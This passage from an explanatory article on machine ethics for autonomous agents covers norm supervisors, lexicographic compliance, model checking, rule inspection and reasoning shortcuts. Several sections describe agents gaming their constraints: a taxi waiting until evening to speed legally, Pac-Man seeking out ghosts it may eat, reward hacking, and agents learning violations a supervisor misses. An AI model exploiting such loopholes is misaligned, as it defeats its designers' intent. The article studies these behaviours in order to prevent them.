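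The supervisor checks only the present step, so it may permit a legal move into a position where every next move breaks a norm. Running a theorem prover at every step also takes computing time. Neufeld tried training agents with the supervisor already in place, so that they never experienced a forbidden move. This worked in ideal conditions, but where deadlocks or other edge cases could occur, it was either ineffective or helped the agents learn to commit violations that the supervisor did not detect.

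### Putting compliance before reward

Another of Neufeld's methods trains the agent to estimate how much reward and how many violations each action will bring in the long run. The agent then applies a lexicographic order: it keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the one among them with the most expected reward. In the taxi example, it keeps the two actions with no violations and drives at 50 km/h, because that action's reward is 60 and the other's is 40. A bonus of a million points for stopping on the road would not change this, because the agent rules out that action before it compares rewards.

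Since the agent estimates long-run violations, it can also avoid a legal move that leads to a violation later. If its estimates are accurate, it never commits an avoidable violation for the sake of reward. But it has to commit violations during training to form these estimates. Small errors in the estimates can also matter a great deal, since a difference between 0.999 and 0.998 eliminates an action that may be just as good. Even with perfect estimates, the agent would give up any benefit to avoid the slightest extra risk of a violation.

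Alcaraz therefore proposes a tolerance, δ. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. The strict order picks the action with a reward of 10. With δ = 0.3, the agent also considers the action with 0.2 expected violations, and picks it because its reward is higher. This brings back trading violations for reward, to a limited extent. As printed, the algorithm applies the tolerance again at every step, so δ does not limit the total number of violations.

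In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use norms that include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without passing through a hazard". Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm, then goes through the states one by one, switching to an action with a higher reward only if the policy still satisfies the norm. They offer a proof that every policy along the way complies and that the process ends at a local optimum, where no single permitted change would increase the reward.

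The check as printed can accept a policy that violates the norm. In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points for each step it spends in the hallway and nothing at its charger, and the norm requires it to reach the charger eventually. Its current policy is to go there at once. To test waiting, the algorithm calculates the robot's chance of reaching the charger if it waits for one step and then follows the current policy. The chance is 100%, so waiting passes the test, and the algorithm adopts it because it earns more points. But under the new policy, the robot waits at every step and never reaches the charger. Makarova and Abbas checked the final policies in their experiments. Checking each new policy as a whole before accepting it would prevent this error.

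Their method also needs a complete model of the environment and does not handle conflicts between norms. They tested it on two environments, with four and six states. For the norm about the hazard, the algorithm got stuck on a policy worse than the best compliant one unless it sometimes chose actions at random. Even with the best amount of randomness, it found the best compliant policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

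### Arguing over whether a norm applies

All these methods depend on whether a norm applies, and stakeholders may disagree about that. Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, represents each stakeholder by a program called an avatar, which contributes arguments. In the debate about the ban on stopping on the road, the taxi company's avatar contributes the argument that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the ban. It withdraws this exemption when the taxi is off duty, and the law enforcement avatar does so when there is a parking spot nearby. π-NoCCHIO resolves the debate as ARIA does, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks. If there is a parking spot nearby, the exemption fails and the ban stands.

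When two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders decides between them. If the ranking doesn't settle the matter, the architecture treats the norm as not applying, so the taxi doesn't have to follow it. This default may be acceptable for a parking norm, but most people would want the opposite for a norm that protects pedestrians.

After each action, the avatars judge the result and return −1 for each violation. The agent learns from these signals and then chooses lexicographically. After training, the company can remove the avatars from the taxi, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments private. Investigators can reconnect them after an accident. On the road, the taxi relies on the numbers it has learned, not on the arguments.

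Alcaraz tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms forbidding driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. The taxi earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost 1 point per step, or half a point if it drove fast. It could pick up one passenger on the road, or another at a parking spot for 5 points less. After two million training steps, the strictly lexicographic taxi committed no violations and scored 77. The best possible score without violations was 79, which the taxi missed because its clock was too coarse to show exactly when the morning ended and its exemption from the stopping ban began.

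In another test, a simulated operator enforced the speed limit at random, whatever exceptions applied, and the taxi learned to obey. On a map with a shortcut across a small piece of pavement, the strict taxi avoided the shortcut, while a taxi with a tolerance of 1 took it and committed one violation. These are good results for a small world, but Alcaraz compared only these two versions of the architecture with each other, so the tests do not show whether a well-chosen penalty would have worked as well.

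In one variant, there was no time penalty until the taxi had picked up a passenger. The taxi scored 140.5, the highest possible score, again without a violation. It waited until evening to pick up the passenger, because a taxi with a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were allowed to speed.

### Obeying the letter of a norm

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A simpler case is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. In Neufeld's version of the game, a ghost is worth 200 points and a food pellet 10. The exception was meant as a last resort, but the agent gains by seeking out orange ghosts. Because this violates no norm, a penalty for violations does not deter the agent, a shield has nothing to block, and a lexicographic order compares only rewards.

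People also avoid norms this way. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners were allowed out to walk their dogs. Someone who adopted a dog for company was not avoiding the norm, but an observer would have seen the same behaviour as from someone who adopted one to get out.

Norm avoidance resembles reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure of its task without doing the task well. The building that hoarded energy to look generous was hacking its reward. The taxi did the task it was rewarded for, delivering its passenger, and the flaw was in the exception to the speed limit. An agent can also do both. For example, a taxi that earned points for mileage might drive in circles until evening.

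Alcaraz cautions against relying on people to write better norms, noting that programmers have often overlooked conceptual flaws. Still, some cases have a simple solution. If orange ghosts were worth no points, Pac-Man would have no reason to look for them. The taxi is harder to fix this way, because saving time is a proper part of its job.

Alcaraz's own remedies extend the lexicographic order. The agent learns how likely each action is to bring about an exception, and it counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. There are three versions:

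- **Lex** minimises violations, then the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then considers reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward: reaching goals that the designer has listed, and avoiding the use of any exception. It therefore never uses an exception merely to earn more reward.
- **Lex-O** also excuses the agent if it brought about an exception while pursuing another listed goal by legitimate means.

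Alcaraz tried them on six tiny worlds, alongside an agent that only maximised reward.

| Situation | Correct behaviour, according to Alcaraz | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, which permits driving on the pavement, and there is no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but there is a detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
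| A building may buy extra energy only if it has used less than the ideal amount | use the ideal amount and buy none | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The building can use less by sharing energy with its neighbours | share, and also buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The tram can wait at a busy stop to serve more passengers | wait, then shorten the next stop instead of speeding | no | yes | yes | yes |

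Only Lex-O succeeded in all six cases. The generous building case is disputable, and Alcaraz suggests Lex-C for anyone who thinks the building should share but not buy. It is also the most like the dog owners' case, because a building that shares energy to gain permission to buy looks the same as one that shares to help its neighbours. Alcaraz argues that an artificial agent cannot have insincere intentions. Under Lex-O the agent doesn't need them, because the designer has provided an excuse by listing sharing as a goal.

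The tests included neither Pac-Man nor the taxi that waited for evening. Nothing in the six worlds happened by chance, which matters because Alcaraz's definition of responsibility has no threshold. If ghosts wander at random, almost any step towards food near an orange ghost makes a meeting slightly more likely than a retreat would. Pac-Man would then count as responsible for the meeting, and under Lex it would lose the game rather than defend itself. Alcaraz suggests adding a tolerance for uncertain worlds, but then someone has to decide how much avoidance to accept.

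Lex-C can also make a legitimate exception useless. A taxi that will reach its destination anyway would never use the exemption for late taxis, unless the designer had listed arriving on time as a goal. None of the remedies covers two agents that trigger exceptions for each other. Alcaraz acknowledges that no existing method can rule out norm avoidance.

### When every action breaks a rule

Sometimes every available action breaks a norm, which Neufeld calls normative deadlock. The supervisor then chooses the action that breaks the fewest norms, treating all norms as equal. A car that must either hit a pedestrian or cross a solid line and drive onto the pavement would hit the pedestrian, because that breaks one norm instead of two.

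Alcaraz suggests giving each norm a weight, or tracking violations of each norm separately and ranking the norms. Weighted norms can tie, as in Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942), which Neufeld recalls. A robot has orders to fetch selenium from a dangerous place. Its duty to obey is weaker than usual because the orders were casual, and its duty to protect itself is stronger because it was expensive. The two duties balance, and the robot circles the selenium until a man risks his life to trigger its stronger duty to protect humans. A random choice between tied duties, like the one Dargasz's robot makes, would have ended the circling.

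Norms can also cover what to do after a violation. In Neufeld's example, a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market. The merchant must keep out of areas with bandits, but if bandits attack, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting. The only way out of the area around its home leads through one group of bandits, but it can walk around a second group. It should therefore enter the first group's area, hand over its goods, and avoid the second.

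Neufeld first translated these norms into linear temporal logic, a common language for safety constraints. Any path through the forest either satisfies such a constraint or violates it. With both norms in force, the merchant could never leave the area around its home. Without the ban on entering, it could walk through both groups of bandits as long as it paid them. The supervisor works better because its logic can derive a new obligation when the merchant has already broken another one.

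It is better still to avoid deadlocks, which the supervisor cannot predict. An agent that has learned to estimate future violations can predict them, but its estimates may be wrong, and Neufeld concludes that the two methods work best together. They can still conflict when breaking a minor norm now is the only way to avoid several violations later. The learned estimates then favour breaking the norm, but the supervisor will block that action as long as any other action complies for the moment.

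## What can an inspector establish by reading the rules?

For now, we assume that every predicate matches its name, so `child_present` is true exactly when a child is present. An inspector may read an agent's rules to explain a past action, predict what the agent will do in a new situation, or prove that it will never do a certain thing. A few clauses are often enough to explain a past decision, but a proof that the robot will never hand a knife to an unsupervised child depends on the whole program.

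### Explaining, predicting and proving

Here is a slightly larger program for the household robot, in which the predicates about people refer to the whole house:

```
hand_over(X) ← asked_for(X), not exception(X)
exception(X) ← dangerous(X), child_present, not supervised
supervised   ← adult_present
lock_door    ← child_present, not supervised
```

Suppose the robot gives a father the bread knife while his daughter is at home. He asked for it, and his presence counts as supervision, so there was no exception. To confirm each "not" in this explanation, an inspector has to check every clause that could have proved the predicate after it. Here each of those predicates has one such clause. If the program had ten clauses for `exception`, the inspector would have to rule out all ten to explain why the robot handed over a cup.

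The parents then notice that an adult asleep on the sofa counts as supervising, so they add an exception to the third line:

```
supervised ← adult_present, not adults_asleep
```

This fixes the problem with the knife. But the robot now also locks the front door at night once the mother is asleep, so the father can't get in after his late shift, even though nobody edited the clause about the door. When rules have exceptions, one edit can change every decision that depends on the edited predicate, including decisions unrelated to the reason for the edit.

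Priorities among rules also make prediction harder. In the logic Dargasz's delivery robot uses, a stronger rule can override a weaker one, so an inspector needs to know every rule the situation triggers, including those that seem irrelevant.

For a single object, the edited program depends on five facts, so a patient person could check all 32 possible situations. With thirty facts, there would be more than a billion. Reading the rules carefully can't replace working out their answers, since the flaws in GenEth's five-line driving principle were found only when someone worked out its answers for new cases.

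### Rules that drive and rules that describe

An inspector also needs to know whether the rules produce the behaviour. In some agents, a program applies the rules before every action. In others, the actions come from an opaque policy, and someone has used ILP afterwards to find rules that fit a record of those actions.

Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, did this for a simulated car. They had trained it by reinforcement learning to put pedestrians' safety first, ahead of its passengers' safety and of reaching its goal. From about 36,000 runs they generated 4,000 examples, and an ILP system returned three rules that cover about 70% of them:

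```
move_fast(D) ← goal_pos(D, G), G > 1, ped_pos(D, P), P > 2
move_slow(D) ← goal_pos(D, G), G < 2, ped_pos(D, P), P > 0
move_slow(D) ← goal_pos(D, G), G > 2, not ped_pos(D, P), distance(P)
```

D is a direction, and G and P are the distances to the goal and to a pedestrian in that direction. Veronese and colleagues say the rules show that the car puts pedestrians' safety before speed. But read literally, the rules recommend driving fast only when a pedestrian is ahead and more than two squares away, so never on an empty road. They also don't mention obstacles.

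Veronese and colleagues then let the rules drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios. Where no rule applied, it moved slowly by default.

| Average per run | Trained policy | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |

They attribute 79% of the obstacle collisions to the default action. The rest, about 0.07 per run, happened while the car was following a learned rule, whereas the trained policy hit no obstacles. Nobody could have discovered from the three rules that the policy had learned to avoid obstacles.

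A rule can fit every recorded decision of a neural policy and still fail to predict new ones. Suppose a household robot has a neural policy, and the rule `hand_over ← asked, not child_present` fits all 1,000 of its recorded decisions. If every child in the record was short, the network might be reacting to height rather than to whether a child is present. It would then hand a knife to a tall eleven-year-old who asked for one. A robot controlled by the rule itself would refuse.

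Rare failures are also easy to miss. A policy that breaks the rule in one situation out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without breaking it. And because a well-trained policy mostly avoids danger, its record contains few examples of how it acts in danger. Descriptive rules are still useful as hypotheses. An inspector who reads that the car speeds up only when someone is ahead can put the car on an empty road and check whether it speeds up there.

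### Checking every input

When the rules do control the agent, a computer can check more cases than any person has time to read. In model checking, a program explores every possible run of a system, or of a model of it, and tests whether a stated property always holds. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes a robot that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations of having or lacking each belief and confirms that the robot always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle.

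*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues) applied this to a program that controls an unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps approaching. A separate planner then proposes three plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate, ranked from 1 (least serious) upwards.

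| Plan | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Turn left | the rule about turning right (2) |
| Return to base | avoiding aircraft (4) |
| Make an emergency landing | the 500-foot rule (2), avoiding objects on the ground (3), avoiding aircraft (4) |

The program chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious, and uses the other violations to break ties. It therefore turns left, and returns to base if that fails. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. Together these properties establish that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every other untried plan violates one at least as serious.

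Proving these four properties is slightly weaker than proving that the aircraft always picks the least bad plan. Returning to base and making an emergency landing both have a worst violation of 4, so the properties would also hold for an aircraft that tried the emergency landing first. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish the stronger claim.

### What a proof takes for granted

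A proof that the agent follows its ranking does not show that the ranking is right. In another scenario in the same paper, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. According to the text, damage to the aircraft itself is the least serious concern and hitting a manned aircraft is the most serious, so the aircraft turns left through the runway lights. But the printed program lists the four ranks in reverse. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a checker could still confirm that it had chosen the least bad option under its ranking. The reversal is probably a slip in an abridged listing, but it shows how easily people can miss an error in four readable lines.

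In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish proofs that the reasoning works as intended from checks that the rules give the right answers in particular scenarios. In one such check, they varied which landing sites were available to an aircraft and confirmed that it landed on a public road only if there was no empty field.

They recommend such checks even after the people affected have approved the rules, because they once made a mistake themselves. They had programmed a smart home to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. At night, people need light to leave the house. Leaving during a fire gained 10 points because it made people safe, and having the lights on lost 1 point because it used electricity. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, so the house did not evacuate them.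 Every line of the model looked sensible, and they had not foreseen the result. They could not agree on a fix then, but now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the light.

Proofs about decisions also depend on what the agent believes. A later paper, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), claims only that the aircraft chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner omits a label, the proof still holds, but the aircraft may choose a worse plan. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out another assumption, that the aircraft's normal operation is already ethical. The program compares plans on ethical grounds only when it has no ordinary plans left.

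A robot can follow its rules at every step and still fail to prevent harm. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a robot meant to stop people from falling into a hole. They gave it four possible actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They confirmed that the robot never picks an action it expects to put a human in the hole unless every other action would do the same. They also placed the robot on a small grid with two people who wander towards a hole. One person never fell in, but the other did with a probability of about 72%. The robot looked only one action ahead, so nobody seemed to be in danger when its first move took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second person.

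The number of cases to check also grows quickly. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified the ethical module of a physical robot, using Asimov's laws only as a test ethical code. With two tasks to choose from, the checker explored 1,192 states in under a minute. With three, they stopped it after a week, then added the assumption that the robot's comparisons between tasks are transitive, and it finished in about three days with 1.7 million states. Without the assumption, the checker found cases in which the robot chose no task. They argue informally that the assumption holds for their robot, but it does not hold for GenEth's driving principle, which can rank three actions in a circle.

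### Obligations and reward

An agent that learns from reward may have no ethical rules to check, but an inspector can write down an obligation and test whether the agent's policy meets it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses the example of a drone that carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds 70% of the time. The drone earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so its reward favors the shortest route, which passes over a playground. Its obligation is to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%.

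Their checker works in three steps:

1. It calculates the policy that earns the most reward.
2. It deletes every action that this policy would not take.
3. It calculates how likely the remaining behaviour is to satisfy the obligation.

The drone's best policy almost always crosses the playground, so it fails. A second algorithm then adjusts the policy, raising the chance of avoiding the playground while that chance is below 75% and raising the reward otherwise. The expected reward falls from 142 to almost 120. The chance of compliance ends up fluctuating around 75%, so someone needs to check the exact version that will fly.

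This check is fast, probably because only one action per state remains. Checking an obligation took about 20 to 25 seconds for a 50,000-state model of a cart balancing a pole. However, the result depends on the model's probabilities, and the cart model was an approximation built from recorded runs. The checker also calculates the best policy itself, so its result applies to a trained agent only if the agent has learned that policy. If several policies are equally good, it checks only one, although the logic requires every optimal policy to comply. For example, if two routes earn the same reward and only one avoids the playground, the checker could still approve the drone. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the algorithm could be changed to check every optimal policy.

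Their experiments also give a reason not to judge a policy by how it behaves behind a shield. They trained agents to collect reward while a shield kept them away from forbidden coins. Without the shield, the agents' chance of complying was below 20% on average.

Other model checkers build their models from norms. The prototype in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) uses an autonomous system's obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions.

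### Checks while the agent runs

A proof covers the rules as they were when the checker ran. If the agent then learns a new exception, the proof may no longer apply. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, therefore proposes that agents also check themselves as they run. In simplified notation, one of the checks is:

```
solve(Act) ← context(C), role(R), allowed(C, R, Act), ethical(C, R, Act)
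```

The agent may perform an action only if this rule approves it and no matching `solve_not` rule blocks it. The context and role matter. For example, a player may shoot an enemy in a video game, but a citizen who meets a real criminal should call the police.

Other checks require something to be true throughout a period of time, at some point in it, or never during it, and can specify a remedy if this requirement isn't met. For example, a household robot might have to put down any knife within five seconds of a child's arrival, and call an adult if it fails to.

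Such checks work even in situations nobody could have predicted, but they cover only what actually happens. The robot detects that it has broken the five-second rule only when the time is up. If the agent learned the definition of `ethical` from examples, the check also repeats any mistakes in that definition. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its rules could rerun a set of standard scenarios as it adapts, and alert someone if its users' preferences conflict with them. This would have revealed the problem with the door in the late-working father's house if one of the scenarios had covered coming home at night.

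### Do people understand the rules they read?

Dyoub and colleagues reason that learned hypotheses are logic programs, "so they are comprehensible by humans". The evidence for this is thin and mixed.

The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding test in 1988. A learning system passes if people who receive its rules do better at the task than people who study only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first demonstration of a system passing, in 2018. In that experiment, mentioned earlier, people could apply a relational definition that they had been unable to work out themselves.

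But rules can also make people do worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game equivalent to noughts and crosses, using explanations in words and pictures generated from learned rules. The explanations helped when the rules were short and easy to apply. When they weren't, people performed significantly worse than those who had learned without explanations. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) also found that people understood more when they were taught simple concepts before complex ones.

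The study closest to an inspector's job is less encouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal constraints on a robot's path in a game of capture the flag and asked them whether every path that met the constraints would keep the robot safe and win the game. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the constraints were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

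People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were especially prone to overconfidence. Even specialists misread such notation, and *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) catalogues misconceptions about a related logic, based on several years of research. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

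These constraints were about timing and movement, so people may find a two-line rule about knives much easier. None of these experiments used ethical rules or compared learned rules with other kinds of explanation an inspector might get, such as a list of similar past cases. The most worrying result for inspection is that participants usually approved constraints that would have let the robot lose, as well as valid ones.

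## Do the rules hold in real situations?

A proof that a robot never hands a knife to an unsupervised child holds in practice only if `child_present` is true whenever a child is there. That depends on the predicate's grounding, the link between the predicate and the robot's sensor data or other inputs. If the robot's vision system misclassifies a girl under a blanket as a pile of cushions, the robot can follow the rule and still hand her the knife.

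### How a refusal becomes a warning

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, ran a learned principle on a simulated robot and on a real one, the small humanoid Nao. The robot can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has been still for a long time, warn that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for something to do. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, describe how it chooses:

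1. It turns sensor data and some initial inputs into ten true-or-false perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication".
2. A decision tree turns these perceptions into a score for each action on each of seven duties. A program learned the tree from examples that the project's ethicist supplied.
3. A principle with ten clauses, learned with GenEth's method, compares the actions in pairs and sorts them.
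4. The robot performs the action at the top.

Suppose the medicine is due, the robot has reminded the patient, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The tree then produces these scores, listed in the order the principle ranks the actions. Every action scores 0 on the other two duties.

| Action | Honouring commitments | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
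|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The rules rank warning above notifying because warning interferes less with the patient's autonomy. They rank it above the other four actions because one clause favours the action that does better at preventing harm, as long as it isn't much worse on certain other duties. In an example from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, no action affects harm and only reminding honours a commitment, so the robot reminds the patient.

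The warning depends on the robot correctly perceiving "refused medication". The robot might mistake a "no" the patient said to her daughter on the phone for a refusal. "Refused" is also vague. If the patient says "not now, after lunch", somebody has to decide whether that is a refusal.

The robot may also lack a perception it needs. None of the ten perceptions records which medicine is due, so with these alone the robot would respond the same way to a refused vitamin tablet and a refused dose of insulin. In the GenEth dialogue about reminders, whether the system should notify anyone depended on that difference.

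Finally, a perception's name may not match what the neural network detects. Suppose a network is trained to detect refusals from recordings in which patients who refused usually pushed the cup away. It might learn to detect a moving cup instead. It would then miss the refusal of a patient who quietly kept her mouth shut, and wrongly detect a refusal when a patient knocked the cup over by accident.

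Small error rates add up when a rule depends on several predicates. If a rule needs five independent predicates and the robot reads each correctly 98% of the time, it reads all five correctly about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). With ten predicates, the figure is about 82%. To read all five correctly 98% of the time, the robot would need to read each one correctly about 99.6% of the time.

Some misreadings do no harm, such as overlooking the child when nobody has asked the robot for the knife. Misreadings are also rarely independent, because one dirty lens can make the robot get several predicates wrong at once.

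Rare events cause a further problem. Suppose a patient refuses one reminder in 50, and the robot classifies both refusals and other replies correctly 98% of the time. Out of 50 replies, it would detect 0.98 real refusals on average and report 0.98 false ones, so half of its warnings would go to patients who had not refused.

The robot treats its perceptions as facts. Liao and colleagues propose letting it reason about them first. In their example, the robot perceives its battery as both low and full. They add a rule that a low battery is not full, and a second rule that a full battery is not low unless the battery is behaving abnormally. If the robot also perceives that the battery is abnormal, it accepts the low reading and rejects the full one. This is a sensible check, but it catches only errors that contradict something else the robot perceives, so it would miss a misheard "no".

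### Words that leave cases open

Some predicates would be hard to apply even with perfect sensors. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in the 1940s to describe how definitions of ordinary words do not settle every new case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later applied the term to rules. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether the ban covers roller skates or a toy car.

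Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Immobile for a long time" is vague, but a designer can fix that by choosing a number of minutes, even a somewhat arbitrary one. No number would settle what counts as "harm", because the difficult cases differ in kind. A care robot that tells a patient a comforting lie may or may not harm him, and we could not decide which by measuring him more precisely.

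Codes of ethics are full of words like "misleading". Dyoub and colleagues observe that the words in customer service codes carry different meanings in different situations. Codes use such words because a ban on a list of specific sentences would be easy to get around, while a word like "misleading" lets a sensible employee recognise a trick that the code's writers had never heard of. But a logic program needs somebody to say whether the word applies.

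The sales chatbot described earlier learned to avoid claims that lack supporting evidence and claims that spread false beliefs. These conditions are narrower than "misleading", which helps because people can argue about the evidence for a particular claim. But the trainer entered `supportEvidence` as a fact, so the rule doesn't help decide whether one small trial paid for by the manufacturer would be enough evidence on its own. Or suppose the chatbot truthfully tells a customer that users of a slimming tea lost three kilos on average, but leaves out that they were also on a diet. The claim has supporting evidence, but whether it "spreads a false belief" depends on whether one judges the sentence itself or what the customer will conclude from it.

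Because of negation as failure, a program treats a message as acceptable if nobody has settled whether it is misleading. Designers could add a third value, "unclear", and send such cases to a person, whose ruling would become a new training example. Courts handle open texture in roughly this way, one precedent at a time. This requires a person to be available and the agent to recognise unclear cases, which is hardest for the kinds of case it has never seen.

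### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Hand-written definitions of predicates don't scale to camera images, so many systems use a neural network to recognise the predicates and logical rules to draw the conclusions. Labelling every predicate in every image is expensive, so people usually label only the final answers, and the network learns the predicates without direct labels. It can learn meanings that satisfy every rule and give every right answer but don't match the predicates' names. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. They had noticed examples since at least 2018, and in 2023 Emanuele Marconato and colleagues were the first to characterise when shortcuts arise. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work since then.

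Suppose the household robot must keep sharp or hot objects away from a child:

```
keep(X) ← sharp(X)
keep(X) ← hot(X)
```

The family labels thousands of photographs "keep" or "hand over", and a network learns to recognise `sharp` and `hot` from these labels. The network could swap the two predicates.

| Object | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Answer under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread knife | sharp | hot | keep |
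| fresh mug of tea | hot | sharp | keep |
| knife from boiling water | sharp and hot | sharp and hot | keep |
| wooden spoon | neither | neither | hand over |

The swap is only one possibility. The network has to classify the spoon as neither sharp nor hot, but it can classify each of the other three kinds of object as sharp, hot or both. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible classifications. All of them give perfect answers, but only one is correct, and more photographs with the same kind of label would not rule out the other 26.

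The family won't notice the swapped predicates until it changes the rules. If the parents decided that a child in oven gloves may have hot objects, the robot would hand a bread knife to a child in oven gloves. Marconato and colleagues give a similar example about driving. A car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still stop whenever it should. If someone reuses its network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

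Shortcuts also undermine inspection. If the robot has swapped the labels `hot` and `sharp`, it would explain that it kept the bread knife because the knife was hot. A proof that it never gives a child anything `sharp` would show only that it never gives a child anything hot, such as a mug of tea.

Ethical rules are especially prone to this problem because an action can be wrong for several reasons. If people label a chatbot's messages only as "unethical" or "acceptable", those labels do little to make a network distinguish dishonesty from a breach of confidence. The ambiguity grows if the system learns the rules as well. It could learn `hand_over ← asked, child_present` together with a predicate `child_present` that is true when no child is there. The robot would behave correctly, but an inspector reading the rule would conclude that it hands over requested items when a child is present.

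### Finding and removing shortcuts

The most direct test is to label the predicates in some images and compare the labels with the network's readings. Without such labels, one can train several networks on the same answers. If they agree about what to keep but disagree about what is hot, the answers did not determine the predicate. Agreement on both is some evidence that the networks learned the right predicate, but they may all have learned the same shortcut.

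Researchers can also look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses answer set programming to check whether a set of constraints allows only the intended meanings. In its example, four kinds of image stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints given to the network are that the first and last digits add up to 3 and that the middle two add up to 3. If each kind of image stands for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy both constraints.

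Adding the constraint that the second digit is 1 leaves two possible assignments, since the first and last digits could still be swapped. (Takemura and colleagues count four, which is correct only if two kinds of image can stand for the same digit.) Their repair program keeps adding constraints until only the intended assignment is left. They prove that the check is correct, but also that the problem is coNP-complete, so the check can become very slow for large sets of rules.

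A similar fix works in the kitchen. If the family also labels which objects belong in the knife block, and only sharp ones do, 4 of the 27 readings remain. If it then labels which objects need to cool down, only the correct reading remains. A moral judge like the one in Dargasz's design could provide such labels through its corrections. A correction like "You should have kept it because it was sharp" is much more useful than the label "keep" because it names the fact that made the action wrong.

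Even a few labels can help a network recognise concepts much more accurately. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests a method that compares each new image with labelled examples of each concept. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most instances of a concept and rarely reports it wrongly. With one labelled example per concept, the score rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits, and from 25% to 94% on a logic task called Kand-Logic.

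Shortcuts are harder to prevent in real street scenes. In an August 2026 version of their review, Marconato and colleagues compare ten methods for preventing them. Researchers had tried four of these methods on BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, and none prevented all shortcuts. The four included direct labels for the concepts and comparison with labelled examples.

When shortcuts remain, some methods make the network report low confidence in `sharp` and `hot` if the training answers could not distinguish them. The robot can use that low confidence as a signal to ask someone. Ordinary networks tend to report high confidence even for badly grounded concepts.

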